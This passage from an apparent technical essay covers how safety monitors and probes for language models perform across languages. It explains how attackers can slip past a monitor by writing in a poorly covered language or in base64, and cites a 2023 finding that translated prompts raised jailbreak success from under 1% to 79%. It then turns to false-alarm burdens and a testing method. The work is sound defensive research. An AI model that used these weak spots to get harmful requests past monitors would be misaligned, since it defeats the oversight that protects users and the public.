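They get their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies most requests and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This second check may not work as well in other languages, because a shift in scores can keep requests from reaching it. In the earlier example, English scores average 0 for safe requests and 4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the probe clears everything below 1.5 without a second check, it clears 0.6% of harmful requests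 in English and 31% in a language where every score is two units lower. Sending every request in an untested language to the language model would avoid this.

The language model may struggle as well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites work in 28 languages in which language models had difficulty judging harm that depends on context. It adds that guard models are now advertised as covering 17 or even 119 languages, but that their multilingual training data rely heavily on machine translations of English. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tests a filter outside the model that compares each request with a fixed list of English jailbreak prompts. The filter worked reliably on some benchmarks but less well when the attacks differed more from the prompts on the list.

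A second deployed system was built for both English and Japanese. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The detector uses the activations of a small Llama model that runs alongside the main one. The companies trained it on synthetic examples to avoid training on customers' real data. The best probes used features from a sparse autoencoder, and they generalized much better to real messages than probes on raw activations.

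Goodfire's system is an example of pooled training rather than transfer, because Goodfire did not train a detector in one language and test it in the other. On synthetic data, the sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes in Japanese and in the mixed set, but not in English. A team that had chosen its method on English data alone could therefore have picked the wrong one for its Japanese customers, though the comparison is rough because the Japanese test used a different version of the model.

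### Why the weakest language matters most

On images of disguised text, OmniGuard's classifier caught at least 98.8% of attacks in four formats but only 0.4% in the fifth, where the text was encoded in base64. The 80% average overstates the protection against attackers who know about this weakness, because they would use base64.

Attackers can choose a language in the same way, using free translation tools. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests in each of 49 languages and 20% in a fiftieth. Its average catch rate over languages is 93.5%. If the weak language makes up 0.1% of harmful requests in the test data, the average over requests is 94.9%. The monitor still catches only 20% of harmful requests from an attacker who writes in the weak language.

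A successful attack also requires the model to answer, and the answer to be useful. Multiplying the three chances gives the overall risk, as in this invented example:

| Language | Monitor misses the request | Model answers it | Answer is useful | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 5% | 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Weak | 80% | 70% | 40% | 22% |

The monitor and the model's own refusals may well fail in the same languages. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused only 4% of harmful requests in Amharic, and Balani and Panda's English probe scored 0.56 on the same model in that language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised the success rate of attacks on a widely used model from under 1% to 79%.

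Models' poor answers in low-resource languages give some protection, but this protection shrinks as models get better at those languages. An operator can also suspend accounts that trigger the monitor. Someone who tries ten languages in turn will trigger it in the languages it covers well. Suspension does not help against an attacker who already knows which language the monitor covers poorly.

### Who bears the false alarms

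An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between languages. Suppose 98% of harmless requests are in English, where the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, and 2% are in a language where it is 25.5%. The overall rate is 1%, which would meet a typical target, but just over half of all false alarms are on requests in the second language.

False alarms accumulate over a conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that a 5% false-alarm rate per message becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten messages if the errors are independent. In the example above, a speaker of the second language would have a 77% chance of at least one within five messages. Errors in real conversations are probably correlated, which would lower these figures. Gao therefore distinguishes a limit on the average false-alarm rate from a limit on the rate in the worst-affected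 group.

People whose work involves dangerous subjects, such as nurses asking about overdoses, are especially likely to have harmless requests flagged. Balani and Panda's AUROCs in the table above allow a rough estimate of how often this would happen. If scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor set to catch 80% of harmful requests would flag about 0.4% of look-alike harmless requests in French, 39% in Swahili and 73% in Amharic.

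Developers may accept some of these errors deliberately. When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless cybersecurity question. This is reasonable if a false alarm only triggers a second check by another model, but harder to justify if the user loses access, particularly in a language with few moderators to review the case.

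### How to test a monitor in other languages

Tests should cover every language in which the model gives useful answers, even if the product does not officially support it, as well as text that mixes languages or uses informal spellings in Latin letters. If the budget is limited, it is sensible to start with languages whose words the model splits into many tokens. These languages tended to lose more AUROC in Balani and Panda's experiments, although the link was uncertain with only nine languages, and Hindi lost little despite a high token count.

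Native speakers should write three sets of prompts in each language: harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Translated prompts can miss local harms and lose the wordplay that makes a dangerous-sounding prompt harmless. A smaller set that pairs literal prompts with locally phrased ones, like the set from Oppong and colleagues, would separate the effect of language from the effect of phrasing.

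The operator should then choose a false-alarm rate, set the threshold for it using harmless prompts in that language, and measure the catch rate on harmful ones. AUROC can't replace this measurement. On a benchmark of AI agents facing hidden malicious instructions, one of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe action. Two other monitors, set for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 19% and 20% on the test data.

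Gao gives the minimum number m of independent harmless examples needed to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α, with a chance δ of being wrong:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59 examples for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. Messages from the same conversation do not count as independent examples. One simple way to make the 1% guarantee hold in 50 languages at once is to divide δ by 50, which raises the minimum to 688 examples per language.

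Using these minimums means catching fewer harmful requests, because the threshold has to be as high as the highest harmless score in the sample. In the earlier example with English scores, a threshold set from 299 harmless requests would typically catch about 87% of harmful ones, compared with 95% at the ideal threshold. More harmless examples narrow the gap. The guarantee holds only if real traffic resembles the test prompts, so a sample of actual harmless requests is better than an invented one.

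Three probes should take the same test, on prompts with no translations in any training set: the English one, a native one, and one trained on several languages but not the target. The pattern of results points to the repair:

| English probe | Native probe | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AUROC, poor catch rate at the English threshold | Good | Shifted scores | A new threshold for that language |
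| Good AUROC on ordinary prompts, poor on look-alikes | Good on both | The English probe relies on topic or wording | Look-alike prompts in training |
| Poor AUROC | Good | The languages use different directions | Pooled training that includes the language |
| Poor AUROC | Poor | The model may not represent the property in a form the probe can read | Translation into English, or a separate classifier |

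If the probe trained on other languages succeeds where the English one fails, the operator may be able to cover more languages without collecting harmful examples in each.

The main result to report is the lowest catch rate in any language, alongside the highest false-alarm rate. Both need enough data, since with 100 harmful prompts in a language, a measured catch rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 94%. The lowest of many such measurements will also understate the true rate. If the true rate were 90% in all 50 languages, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 83%. Retesting the few lowest-scoring languages on new prompts shows which of them are weak.

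The whole test has to be repeated when the developer updates the model, because an old probe can still rank examples as well as before while its false-alarm rate rises.
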